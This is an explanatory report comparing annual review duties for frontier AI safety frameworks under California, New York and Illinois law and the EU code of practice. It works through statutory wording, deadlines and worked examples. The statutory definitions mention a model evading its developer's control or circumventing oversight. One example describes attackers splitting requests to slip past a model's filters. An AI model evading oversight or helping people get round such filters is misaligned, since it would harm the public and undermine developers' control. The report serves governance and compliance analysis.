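# Yearly review of frontier AI safety frameworks under US state law and the EU code of practice

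## What frontier AI safety frameworks are and how yearly review became law

A frontier AI safety framework is a published document in which a developer of the most capable AI models explains how it assesses, manages and limits severe risks from those models. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California, New York and Illinois have since made them compulsory for the largest developers, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) opens its safety chapter with a commitment to adopt one. The US statutes call the document a "frontier AI framework", and the EU code calls it a "Safety and Security Framework". The three state laws also provide for an annual review of the document, and the EU code provides for a framework assessment at least every twelve months.

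### What a framework contains

The core of a typical framework is a set of if-then rules. Suppose a developer worries that one of its models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It first defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious, such as being able to guide a person with basic biology training through the production of a dangerous virus. Next it chooses a test. It might give one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine, set both the same harmless laboratory task, and compare how far they get. If the group with the model does much better, the model has crossed the threshold. The developer must then add filters that block requests for this kind of help before releasing the model. It must also tighten security around the model's weights, the learned numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run without any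 filters. If the two groups perform about equally, the developer can release the model with ordinary protections.

California's law, SB 53, puts the same chain into legal language. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, requires a framework to describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. Seven further topics complete the list:

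- use of national and international standards
- use of outside assessors
- revisiting and updating the framework
- security of unreleased model weights
- response to safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that circumvents oversight

The same ten topics appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). New York's wording differs slightly, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California and Illinois require them to describe only how they "approach" it. That could give New York's regulator a stronger basis for objecting to a vague framework.

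The three statutes leave each company to choose the thresholds, tests and safeguards in its framework. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This flexibility means that a framework's quality depends on the company's choices, and the annual review is the only fixed occasion when the statutes require the company to revisit them.

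The EU code specifies more of what a framework must contain. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. They must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. This estimate is useful to anyone who later checks the framework, because they can compare it with what happened.

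### Framework, risk assessment and review

A framework is a standing set of rules for all of a developer's frontier models, and a risk assessment applies those rules to one model. In the example above, the developer runs the volunteer study on its new model, finds a large difference between the groups and adds the filters. Under the US laws, a large developer must publish a transparency report summarising the assessment and its results by the time it deploys the model. Under the EU code, the developer sends a Model Report on that model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A large developer that deploys five new frontier models in a year must publish five sets of summaries under the US laws, and it may do so without changing its framework.

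Reviewing the framework means questioning its rules. The threshold may be too high or too low. The volunteer study may no longer distinguish between models, because every recent model gives its users a large advantage. Outsiders may have found reliable ways around the filters. A careful risk assessment can miss these problems because it takes the rules as given, and a model can pass every test when the tests are outdated. A company could also review its framework thoroughly without examining any particular model.

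SB 53 requires a permanent framework that the developer reviews at least once a year and updates "as appropriate". Summaries of the laws sometimes blur the distinction between reviewing a framework every year and producing a new one. For example, *California's SB 53*, an otherwise detailed explainer from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the law as requiring an "annual" framework.

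### From voluntary policies to statute

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These were legally non-binding promises to publish frameworks with risk thresholds.

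California's first attempt to legislate went well beyond requiring published frameworks. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, put safety protocols in place before training began and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, hire independent auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then convened a group of experts. Their final report, delivered on 17 June 2025, recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify". Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold most of the technical expertise, while public bodies gain the means to check their claims.

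Wiener rebuilt SB 53 on that basis. On 9 July 2025 he added a duty to publish safety protocols, and his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the change as codifying what leading developers had already promised. The legislature made the same argument in the final act, finding that the major developers already published frameworks as good practice but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state law of its kind, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

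The EU code appeared on 10 July 2025, a day after Wiener's amendments. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). It was meant to help companies meet duties in the EU's AI Act that began to apply on 2 August 2025.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature originally passed was stricter and would have prohibited the deployment of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*), but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes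 her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the original text and replaced it with one much like California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and only five senators voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law requires a yearly independent audit, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have. Parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties take effect on 1 January 2028.

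New York and Illinois copied California's sentence on annual review word for word. Within about nine months, a voluntary company practice became a legal duty in three states, with little sign that legislators considered other intervals.

### Who the rules cover

The US laws classify developers by computing power and revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must have a framework and review it every year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents. *Illinois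 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the thresholds "materially identical" in the three states.

The EU rules have a lower computing threshold than the US laws and no revenue test. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a model falls into the strictest category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure. The Commission can also place a model in this category if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

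Both thresholds can change. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself through delegated acts. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions, but any change needs a vote of the legislature.

### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The three state laws concern "catastrophic risk", which they define in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

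- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Both the scale and the type of conduct have to match. A million small frauds that add up to $1 billion do not count as one incident. A cyberattack that a human operator closely directs falls outside the second item, however much damage it does. The statutes also exclude risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form.

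The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, ties the EU's term "systemic risk" to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no casualty figure or dollar amount. A company under both regimes may therefore need rules in its framework for harms that the US statutes do not cover.

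### Binding statutes and a voluntary code

Under the state laws, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, so a company that ignores a safeguard it has published breaks the law as well as its own policy. In California, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois allows the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

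In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The framework and the twelve-month review interval come from the voluntary code of practice, not from Article 55. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, while non-signatories must show the Commission that they meet the same duties by other adequate means.

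Signing the code is convenient but does not make a company immune from enforcement. The code's stated objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act by demanding information, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Judging by the wording of the two texts, a signatory that skipped its framework assessment would break a commitment in the code and lose part of its evidence of compliance, but the AI Office would still have to establish a breach of the Act itself.

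Most of the leading developers have signed the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which has not signed, has the same duties under Article 55 for any model with systemic risk, but it has not committed under the code to assessing a framework every twelve months.

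## The yearly review duty in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois impose the annual review in an identical sentence, which requires a large frontier developer to "review and, as appropriate, update its frontier AI framework at least once per year". The sentence appears in subdivision (b)(1) of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, subdivision 2(a) of the New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026; General Business Law section 1421) and section 10(b)(1) of the Illinois General Assembly's Public Act 104-0538. None of the three acts defines "review" or "year", so readers have to infer much of the duty's meaning from grammar, neighbouring provisions and each company's own framework.

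### What the sentence fixes

The words "as appropriate" come directly before "update", so they qualify only the duty to update. A company must review its framework every year, even if nothing seems to have changed, but it has to amend the framework only if an amendment is appropriate.

Short summaries of the laws tend to leave out this structure. Two summaries of the Illinois act, for example, describe duties that the enacted text does not support. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *IL SB0315* (2026), says companies must "annually update" their frameworks, which would require a change every year. A client note by Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes a duty to "review or update" at least annually, and under that wording a quick edit could replace a review.

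The review covers the whole framework. A company that lowers its threshold for biological weapons without looking at the other nine required topics has updated part of its framework but has probably not reviewed it.

However, a reviewer could conclude that the framework's tests are well designed without checking whether the company ran them, because a separate provision (subdivision (a) in California) requires the company to comply with the framework.

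### What the sentence leaves open

The statutes specify only how often a large developer must review its framework. If a safety manager rereads the framework, decides that it still looks reasonable and writes nothing down, it is hard to say whether the company has done its annual review.

The state laws put the duty on the company but don't specify who must do the review, so the company could give the work to a board committee, an outside firm, a junior employee or one of its own AI models. The laws also don't specify any evidence the reviewer must read, such as the past year's test results, the company's incident reports or outside research on how people get around its filters. A lawyer for the state could argue that the ordinary meaning of "review" implies some serious examination, and a review done in a single afternoon might fail on that ground, but a court would have to decide how much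 examination is enough.

The statutes require changes to the framework only "as appropriate" and do not specify who decides what is appropriate. If the company decides, the duty to update has little force. If a court can form its own view, an attorney general could argue that a company should have replaced a test that gives the same result for every recent model. California's wording gives some support for letting a court decide. It expressly lets the company choose a reasonable schedule for summaries of internal-use risk, with the phrase "specified by the large frontier developer", but the review sentence has no such phrase. Even so, a judge may hesitate to overrule a company's engineers on a technical question, and the company will usually have more evidence than the state.

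The statutes also do not require any record of a review that leads to no change. The duty to publish within 30 days applies only when the company makes a material modification. The framework section's general record-keeping rule covers only information that a company redacts from its publications, which it must keep for five years. A company that reviewed its framework thoroughly and found nothing to change may therefore look the same as one that forgot to review it. If the company that forgot later claimed to have done the review, it would risk breaking the separate ban on materially false statements about compliance with its framework, but it would not run that risk by staying silent.

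### Calendar year or twelve months

The phrase "at least once per year" has two plausible meanings. It may require one review in each calendar year. A company could then comply by reviewing its framework on 2 January 2026 and again on 30 December 2027, 727 days later. Or it may require a review within twelve months of the previous one, in which case the second review would be due by 2 January 2027.

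The wording of the statutes supports both readings. California requires internal-use summaries "every three months", and New York requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts "every two years". If legislators had wanted to cap the gap between reviews, they could have written "every twelve months" in the same way, and "once per year" sounds more like a count of events within a period. However, all three acts measure a company's revenue in "the preceding calendar year", so the drafters knew that phrase and did not use it for the review. The purpose of the duty also favours a twelve-month limit, since a gap of almost two years is hard to reconcile with the ordinary idea of an annual review.

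Each state also has a general rule on what "year" means in its laws, and the three rules differ.

New York's definition of a year best supports the twelve-month reading. Section 58, the New York State Legislature's *Year in statute, contract and public or private instrument*, defines a year in a statute as 365 days or twelve months. A New York court used this rule in *Grace v. Board of Education*, a 1960 dispute over a teacher whose probation had to last at least one year. The teacher argued that the year ended with the school year on 30 June, which would have given her tenure before the board acted against her in July. A lower court had agreed, but the later decision started from the definition in section 58. The case is only a partial guide to the annual review, because a probation begins on the day of appointment, while the sentence requiring the review gives no starting day.

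Illinois law favors the opposite reading. The Illinois General Assembly's *5 ILCS 70/1.10* (1945), part of the state's rules for interpreting statutes, makes "year" a calendar year "unless otherwise expressed", and nothing in the review sentence clearly expresses otherwise. The Illinois General Assembly's *815 ILCS 205/10* (1879) supports a counterargument, because it makes a year twelve calendar months "in all computations of time". But that provision is part of a statute on interest, and a court would more naturally start with the general rule.

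California law is the least clear on how long a year is. The California Legislature's *Government Code § 6803* (1951) defines a year as 365 days, but the review duty is in a different code, and it is uncertain how widely the section's definitions apply. An article in the National Law Review describes a disagreement over the same section's definition of a half year as 182 days. An earlier decision, *Davis*, had applied that figure to a period of six months, but the Court of Appeal declined to follow it and used 182 days or six calendar months, whichever was longer.

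Even if the 365-day definition applies, it sets the length of a year but not its start date. If the 365-day periods run from the law's first day, 1 January 2026, they match the calendar years, even in leap years, because section 6803 counts 29 February and the day before it as one day. Two reviews 727 days apart would still fall in successive periods. Reviews could not be that far apart if each period ran from the previous review, but no definition of "year" in the three states settles whether it does.

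The twelve-month reading keeps frameworks more up to date, but it is harder for outsiders to apply because the deadline depends on the date of the last review, which the company may never have published. Under the calendar-year reading, everyone knows that a review is due by 31 December.

New York can settle the matter without going to court. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that replaced the original act, lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt rules implementing the law "as needed". A rule that defined the interval would bind companies only in New York, though a company with one framework for the whole country would have good reason to follow it everywhere. Until the meaning is settled, the cautious course is to complete each review within 365 days of the last. That schedule satisfies both readings in all three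 states, because it also puts at least one review in every calendar year.

### When the first reviews fall due

Under both readings, a company that a law covers from the first day has its first review due at the end of the first year. The readings first differ on when the second review is due. The table is based on a company that carries out its first review on 1 July of the first year.

| State | Framework duty begins | First review due | Second review due, calendar-year reading | Second review due, twelve-month reading |
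|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | End of 2026 | 31 December 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | End of 2027 | 31 December 2028 | 1 July 2028 |
| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | End of 2028 | 31 December 2029 | 1 July 2029 |

As of early December 2026, no yearly review has come due under any of the three laws, and the first California deadline is weeks away. Some developers last revised their voluntary frameworks before 2026, but California's duty began on 1 January of that year, so they have no clear reason to count the year from the earlier revision.

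The Illinois review duty is best read as applying from 2028. The duty to write and publish a framework applies "Beginning January 1, 2028", and the review sentence that follows, though it has no start date of its own, presumably refers to that framework. Wilson Sonsini also places the framework obligations in 2028. Read very literally, the review sentence could apply a year earlier, with the rest of the act, and require a company to review in 2027 whatever framework it already has. The difference is small in practice, because a company covered in Illinois will normally be covered in California and New York too, and will owe a review there in 2027 anyway.

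The two readings can set different first deadlines for companies that qualify later. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold qualifies from 1 January, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, and both readings again give the same first deadline. But a company already above the threshold may qualify in the middle of a year by starting to train its first frontier model. If it does so in October 2027, the calendar-year reading requires a review by 31 December, when the framework is less than three months old. The twelve-month reading gives it until October 2028. The company could argue that writing the framework counted as the first year's review, although the statutes list writing and reviewing as separate duties. Illinois gives newly qualifying developers at least 90 days before the audit duty applies, but none of the three laws has a similar rule for the first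 review.

### The fuller wording in earlier bills

Earlier bills had more specific wording. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, required developers to review their "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a framework, every year. The review had "to account for any changes to the capabilities of the covered model" and to industry best practices, and the developer had to modify the protocol "if necessary". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, used almost the same words.

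SB 1047 never became law, and New York replaced its sentence on yearly review before any review under it could come due. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that a bill to amend the act followed on 6 January 2026, eighteen days after Governor Hochul signed the act.

The main loss is that the law no longer sets a minimum for what the review must cover. If a company's January model gave amateurs almost no help with a dangerous laboratory procedure and its October model gave them a great deal, a December review that ignored the October results would clearly have broken the law under the earlier bills' wording. An attorney general could have asked the company which changes in capability it considered and what it did about them. Under the present wording, the attorney general first has to persuade a court that a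 review must take new capabilities into account. Most judges would probably accept this, given the purpose of the frameworks.

The present laws also omit some supporting provisions. Both earlier texts required developers to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol, with "records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as the model was available plus five years. This would have given an investigator a reliable history of every change, including immaterial ones, though not a record of reviews that changed nothing. Both texts also required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, whom an investigator could have questioned. The present laws require only that the framework describe the company's "internal governance practices", although in Illinois the auditor must assess how the company designates and empowers senior staff.

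SB 1047 would have required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had met them. This would have given a reviewer a definite text to examine. The present laws have no equivalent, though New York's requirement for detail partly overlaps with it.

The shorter sentence has advantages over the earlier bills, which named only two things to consider, capabilities and industry practice. A company could have treated that list as complete, but neither item covers a theft of model weights, a failure of internal oversight or the discovery that a test measured the wrong thing. An unqualified duty to review the framework covers all of these, because they all bear on topics the framework must address.

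SB 1047 also tied the review to "the covered model", so a developer could have considered only changes to the model for which it wrote the protocol, even though the more important changes often come with the next model. The original RAISE Act partly corrected this by referring to a developer's "frontier models" in the plural. The present laws go further by requiring a framework that applies to all of a company's frontier models and a review of that whole framework.

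Industry best practice is a doubtful benchmark when the industry consists of a few companies. If the leading developers all relaxed a safeguard under competitive pressure, a reviewer could cite the new practice as a reason to do the same. Legislators removed the explicit instruction to consider changes in best practice and capabilities at every review, but the present laws still address both. They treat best practice more broadly, requiring a framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". An annual review should therefore at least cover whether that description is still accurate. A framework must also describe how the company sets and assesses its thresholds, so capabilities remain relevant.

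The change from "if necessary" to "as appropriate" is harder to assess. A modification can be appropriate without being necessary, so the new phrase might require updates in more cases. But it also sounds more permissive, and companies will presumably read it that way. Until a court rules, neither reading deserves much weight.

### How each company supplies its own criteria

The present laws make up for part of this loss in another way. Paragraph (6), one of the ten topics in California's subdivision (a), requires the framework to describe how the company approaches "revisiting and updating" it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". New York has the same requirement in subdivision 1(f) and Illinois in section 10(a)(6). California's paragraph (6) also covers how the company decides that it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report.

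Neither earlier bill covered the criteria that trigger updates, which determine when a company must start considering a change. SB 1047 required a detailed description of "the procedure by which the safety and security protocol may be modified", which concerns how a change happens once someone wants one.

Because a company must comply with its own framework, what it writes there about its reviews becomes a legal obligation. Take a company whose framework contains these commitments:

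- The chief scientist leads a full review every year and presents the findings to the board.
- The review covers all capability tests, safety incidents and security breaches since the last one.
- An extra review begins within 30 days if a model crosses a capability threshold or outsiders defeat a major safeguard.
- The company keeps written minutes, including when it decides to change nothing.

Those four lines answer most of the questions the statutory sentence leaves open. They identify the reviewer and the evidence, add occasions for review beyond the yearly one and create a record. If the company then counted the December afternoon described earlier as its annual review, it would violate its own framework, whatever "review" means in the statute. A company could also settle the dating problem by promising in its framework to complete each review within twelve months of the last. It would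 then have to keep to that interval even if a court later adopted the calendar-year reading.

A commitment in a company's own framework may be easier to enforce than the legal duty to review the framework each year. New York's penalty provision, for example, expressly covers a company that fails to comply with its own framework but does not list a failure to carry out the annual review.

The arrangement is weak because each company decides how much to promise. The word "any" in "any criteria that trigger updates" suggests that a company may have no such criteria, in which case it has nothing to describe. A company could claim to have covered the topic by writing that it "revisits this framework periodically and updates it in light of relevant developments", which commits it to almost nothing beyond the statutory minimum. The company with the four commitments has given the attorney general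 four more ways to find a violation, so it has taken on more legal risk than its vaguer competitor. Companies may still choose to be specific because customers, investors or staff expect it, but the liability rules alone encourage vagueness.

A company can also rewrite its criteria, since the statutes do not prohibit it from removing a trigger from its framework if the trigger turns out to be inconvenient. If the change is a material modification, the company must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which at least exposes the decision to criticism.

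New York requires companies to describe each topic "in detail", including the criteria for updates. A promise to revisit the framework "periodically" is hard to call detailed. The attorney general could argue that a framework with such a promise is not a "compliant document", the term that New York's penalty provision uses for what companies must publish. This argument is limited because "in detail" governs how fully a company describes its process, not how good the process is. A company could meet the requirement by explaining at length that one manager rereads the framework every December.

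New York's requirement applies from 1 January 2027. If a developer publishes one framework for all three states, its passage on reviews will have to meet New York's standard from that date. The same detail will then be binding in California, and in Illinois from 2028, because both states' laws require developers to comply with their frameworks.

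## The twelve-month framework assessment in the EU code of practice

The EU code of practice is more specific than the US statutes about what a company must check and when it must check early. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the published text of the Safety and Security chapter, puts the rules in the first of its ten commitments. Under Commitment 1, a signatory creates a framework (Measure 1.1), implements it (1.2), keeps it up to date (1.3) and gives the AI Office access to it (1.4). The framework assessment is part of Measure 1.3.

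### Creating and implementing the framework

Besides risk tiers and forecasts, Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe who in the company is responsible for managing risk, whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions about its models, and how the company will update the framework. The company must also explain how it decides that an updated version is "confirmed", meaning it has every approval the company's own governance rules require. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published a sample framework with separate headings in its updates section for assessment triggers, assessment contents and a changelog. A company that filled in those headings would also meet the US requirement to describe its criteria for updates.

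A provider must notify the Commission when a model meets, or will meet, the AI Act's criteria for systemic risk. It must confirm its first framework within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, so an earlier launch in the United States does not count.

Measure 1.2 requires two levels of checking. Throughout a model's life, the company runs light, often automated tests at trigger points set in advance, such as whenever training compute doubles or access expands to new users. It also monitors the model after release and takes account of serious incidents. The company carries out a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market, and again if its reasons for accepting the risk weaken materially. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides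 whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

These checks concern models, but they are also how a company is most likely to discover a fault in its framework. Suppose a company assumes in its framework that no model will be able to plan a cyberattack on its own before 2029, then finds one that can during a light test in 2027. The company now has a reason to question the framework as well as the model. If it stopped testing, it would find fewer reasons to question its framework, but it would be breaking Measure 1.2.

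### What starts a framework assessment

A company must assess its framework every twelve months, starting from the day it places the model on the market, or as soon as it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined", whichever comes first.

The code gives three examples of grounds for an early assessment:

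- The company is going to change how it develops models, and it can reasonably foresee that the change will make the risk from at least one model unacceptable.
- A serious incident or a near miss has occurred, with one of its own models or a similar one, and probably indicates that the risk from at least one of its models is unacceptable.
- The risk from at least one of its models has changed materially or is likely to, for instance because safeguards have become less effective or the model has gained new capabilities.

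These grounds cover more than a company's own accidents. The words "or will be" include problems that have not happened yet. A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Because the second example includes similar models, an incident at one developer can also oblige its competitors to assess their frameworks.

A serious incident does not automatically trigger an assessment. If a company's risk analysis already allowed for occasional incidents of that kind, and the company still has good evidence that the overall risk is acceptable, one more might not require an assessment. The company makes that judgement first, but the wording lets the AI Office disagree, because the test is whether the company had reasonable grounds, not whether it drew the right conclusion from them.

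All three examples mainly concern adequacy. Adherence could be at risk if, say, the team that runs the safety tests lost half its staff just before a major release.

The twelve-month rule is unclear for most signatories because it refers to "the model" in the singular and they have several. If each model has its own twelve-month period, a company that places four models on the market in a year would have to do four scheduled assessments of the same framework the next year. If there is a single period that restarts with each new model, a company that releases one every few months would never have to do a scheduled assessment. Neither result makes much sense. The better reading is probably that the period starts with the first model and that one assessment covers all the models in use at the time. Under a recital in the chapter, signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate,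 which supports this reading.

### Adequacy and adherence

A framework assessment has two parts. The adequacy part covers whether the framework's processes and measures are appropriate for the risks from the company's models. It must account for how the company develops, releases and uses its models now, and how it expects to do so over the next twelve months. A framework can therefore be inadequate because of a model that does not exist yet. For example, if a company plans to release a model in the autumn that can run unsupervised for weeks, but its framework only has tests for short conversations, an assessment in the spring should find the framework inadequate.

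The adherence part must list any departures from the company's framework since the last assessment, with the reasons for them, and any measures the company needs to take to keep following the framework. If either list shows a risk of future lapses, the assessment must include a plan to fix the problem.

A framework's adequacy and a company's adherence to it can fail separately. A company may run every test its framework requires although the tests no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. That company needs to rewrite its framework. Another company may have excellent rules on protecting model weights but leave a copy on a poorly secured server for a month. It needs to change its conduct, and rewriting the framework could make matters worse if it lowered the standard to match what staff were doing.

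The code does not specify who carries out the assessment. The closest provision is Measure 8.1, which requires companies to assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate and for reporting on this to the board or a similar body. One way to do this is to put an executive who does not also run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk management. A framework assessment led by the head of product would be hard to reconcile with that separation, but the code does not rule it out.

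### Updates, records and notification

After an assessment, the company must make any appropriate updates "without undue delay", so that the framework stays accurate and at least "state-of-the-art". The code defines this term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. This is stricter than the industry best practice standard in California's vetoed SB 1047, and a company that relaxed a safeguard because its competitors had might not meet it.

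Each update needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the AI Office unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. This period starts when the company approves the update, so a company whose board meets once a quarter could hold a finished revision for weeks beforehand, and only the words "without undue delay" limit that wait.

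The company does not have to send the assessment to the AI Office. If it concludes that nothing needs to change, the Office receives nothing and may not know that an assessment took place. Measure 10.1 partly addresses this by requiring companies to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management, so that they can demonstrate compliance if the Office asks. A decision to leave the framework unchanged presumably counts as one. But the company does not have to compile this information until the Office asks for it, and the chapter's ten-year retention rule appears to apply only to technical documentation, such as descriptions of models and their evaluations.

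### A worked example

Suppose a company places a model on the EU market on 1 March 2027 and adopts its first framework for that model. In July it learns that criminals used the model to break into a hospital's computer network. The company's filters missed the attack because the criminals had split it into many harmless-looking requests. The same method would work on the company's other models, so the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its framework is no longer adequate.

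| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company notifies the Commission that the model will meet the systemic-risk criteria |
| 1 February 2027 | Last day to confirm the framework, four weeks after the notice |
| 8 February 2027 | Last day to give the AI Office access, if the company confirmed the framework on 1 February |
| 1 March 2027 | The company places the model on the market, and the twelve months begin |
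| 8 July 2027 | The company learns of the break-in and its model's role in it |
| 13 July 2027 | Last day for the initial incident report to the AI Office, five days later |
| 20 August 2027 | The company completes its framework assessment |
| 10 September 2027 | The board approves the revised framework |
| 17 September 2027 | Last day to give the AI Office access to the revised framework |
| 1 March 2028 | Next assessment due, on the most cautious reading |

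The company chose the dates of 20 August and 10 September itself, since the code sets no fixed deadline for completing an early assessment or approving the changes that follow. A company that took until December would not have missed a deadline, but it would have trouble showing that it had acted properly.

The assessment in August finds two problems. The framework required staff to test the filters only against single requests, which is a failure of adequacy, so the company writes a new test. Staff had also skipped two required monthly filter checks, which is a failure of adherence, so the company draws up a plan to prevent more skipped checks. The AI Office will learn about the new test from the changelog in September. It may not learn about the skipped checks unless it asks or they come up in the company's report on the incident.

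The date of the next assessment depends on how an early assessment affects the schedule. On a literal reading, the twelve months run from the market date, so the next assessment is due by 1 March 2028. A company could argue that a new twelve-month period began with the August assessment, which would move the date to 20 August 2028. This argument has some logic, because the August assessment had to look twelve months ahead. On a third reading, the August assessment was an early version of the one due in March 2028, so the next is due only in March 2029. That would leave more than eighteen months between assessments, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires one every twelve months.

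### Comparison with the US duty

| | US state laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | Not stated; probably the day the duty first applies to the company | The day the company places the model on the EU market |
| Required content | None specified | Adequacy now and over the next twelve months; adherence since the last assessment |
| Early triggers | Only those the company writes into its own framework | Reasonable grounds to believe that adequacy or adherence has been or will be materially undermined |
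| Recipient of the result | None; the company must publish material modifications within 30 days | None by default; the AI Office gets each confirmed update within five business days and can ask for records |

The most important difference is what the assessment must cover. An assessment that ignored a dangerous new capability would clearly fall short of the code, but the US wording leaves it unclear whether a review with the same omission would comply. The US review has no equivalent to the adherence part of the code's assessment.

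The code's triggers for an early assessment are also stronger, because a company cannot remove them by editing its framework. A US company can remove the triggers it wrote itself that way.

The two systems differ less on who receives the result. Neither automatically gives outsiders the review itself, but the EU regulator sees more of the changes because it gets unredacted access to every confirmed update, including minor ones.

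A signatory that placed a covered model on the market in August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for these models began, would have owed its first scheduled assessment by August 2026, before any US review came due. A drawback of counting from the date a company places its first model on the market is that the company may have written its framework months earlier, so the framework can be well over a year old by the first scheduled assessment.

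A company under both regimes could combine the two duties. An EU assessment that is completed within 365 days of the previous one and covers all ten topics in the US laws should also satisfy the annual review requirement in all three states. A US review alone would not necessarily satisfy the EU code, because it may contain neither an outlook for the coming year nor a check on adherence.

### How the interval grew from six months to twelve

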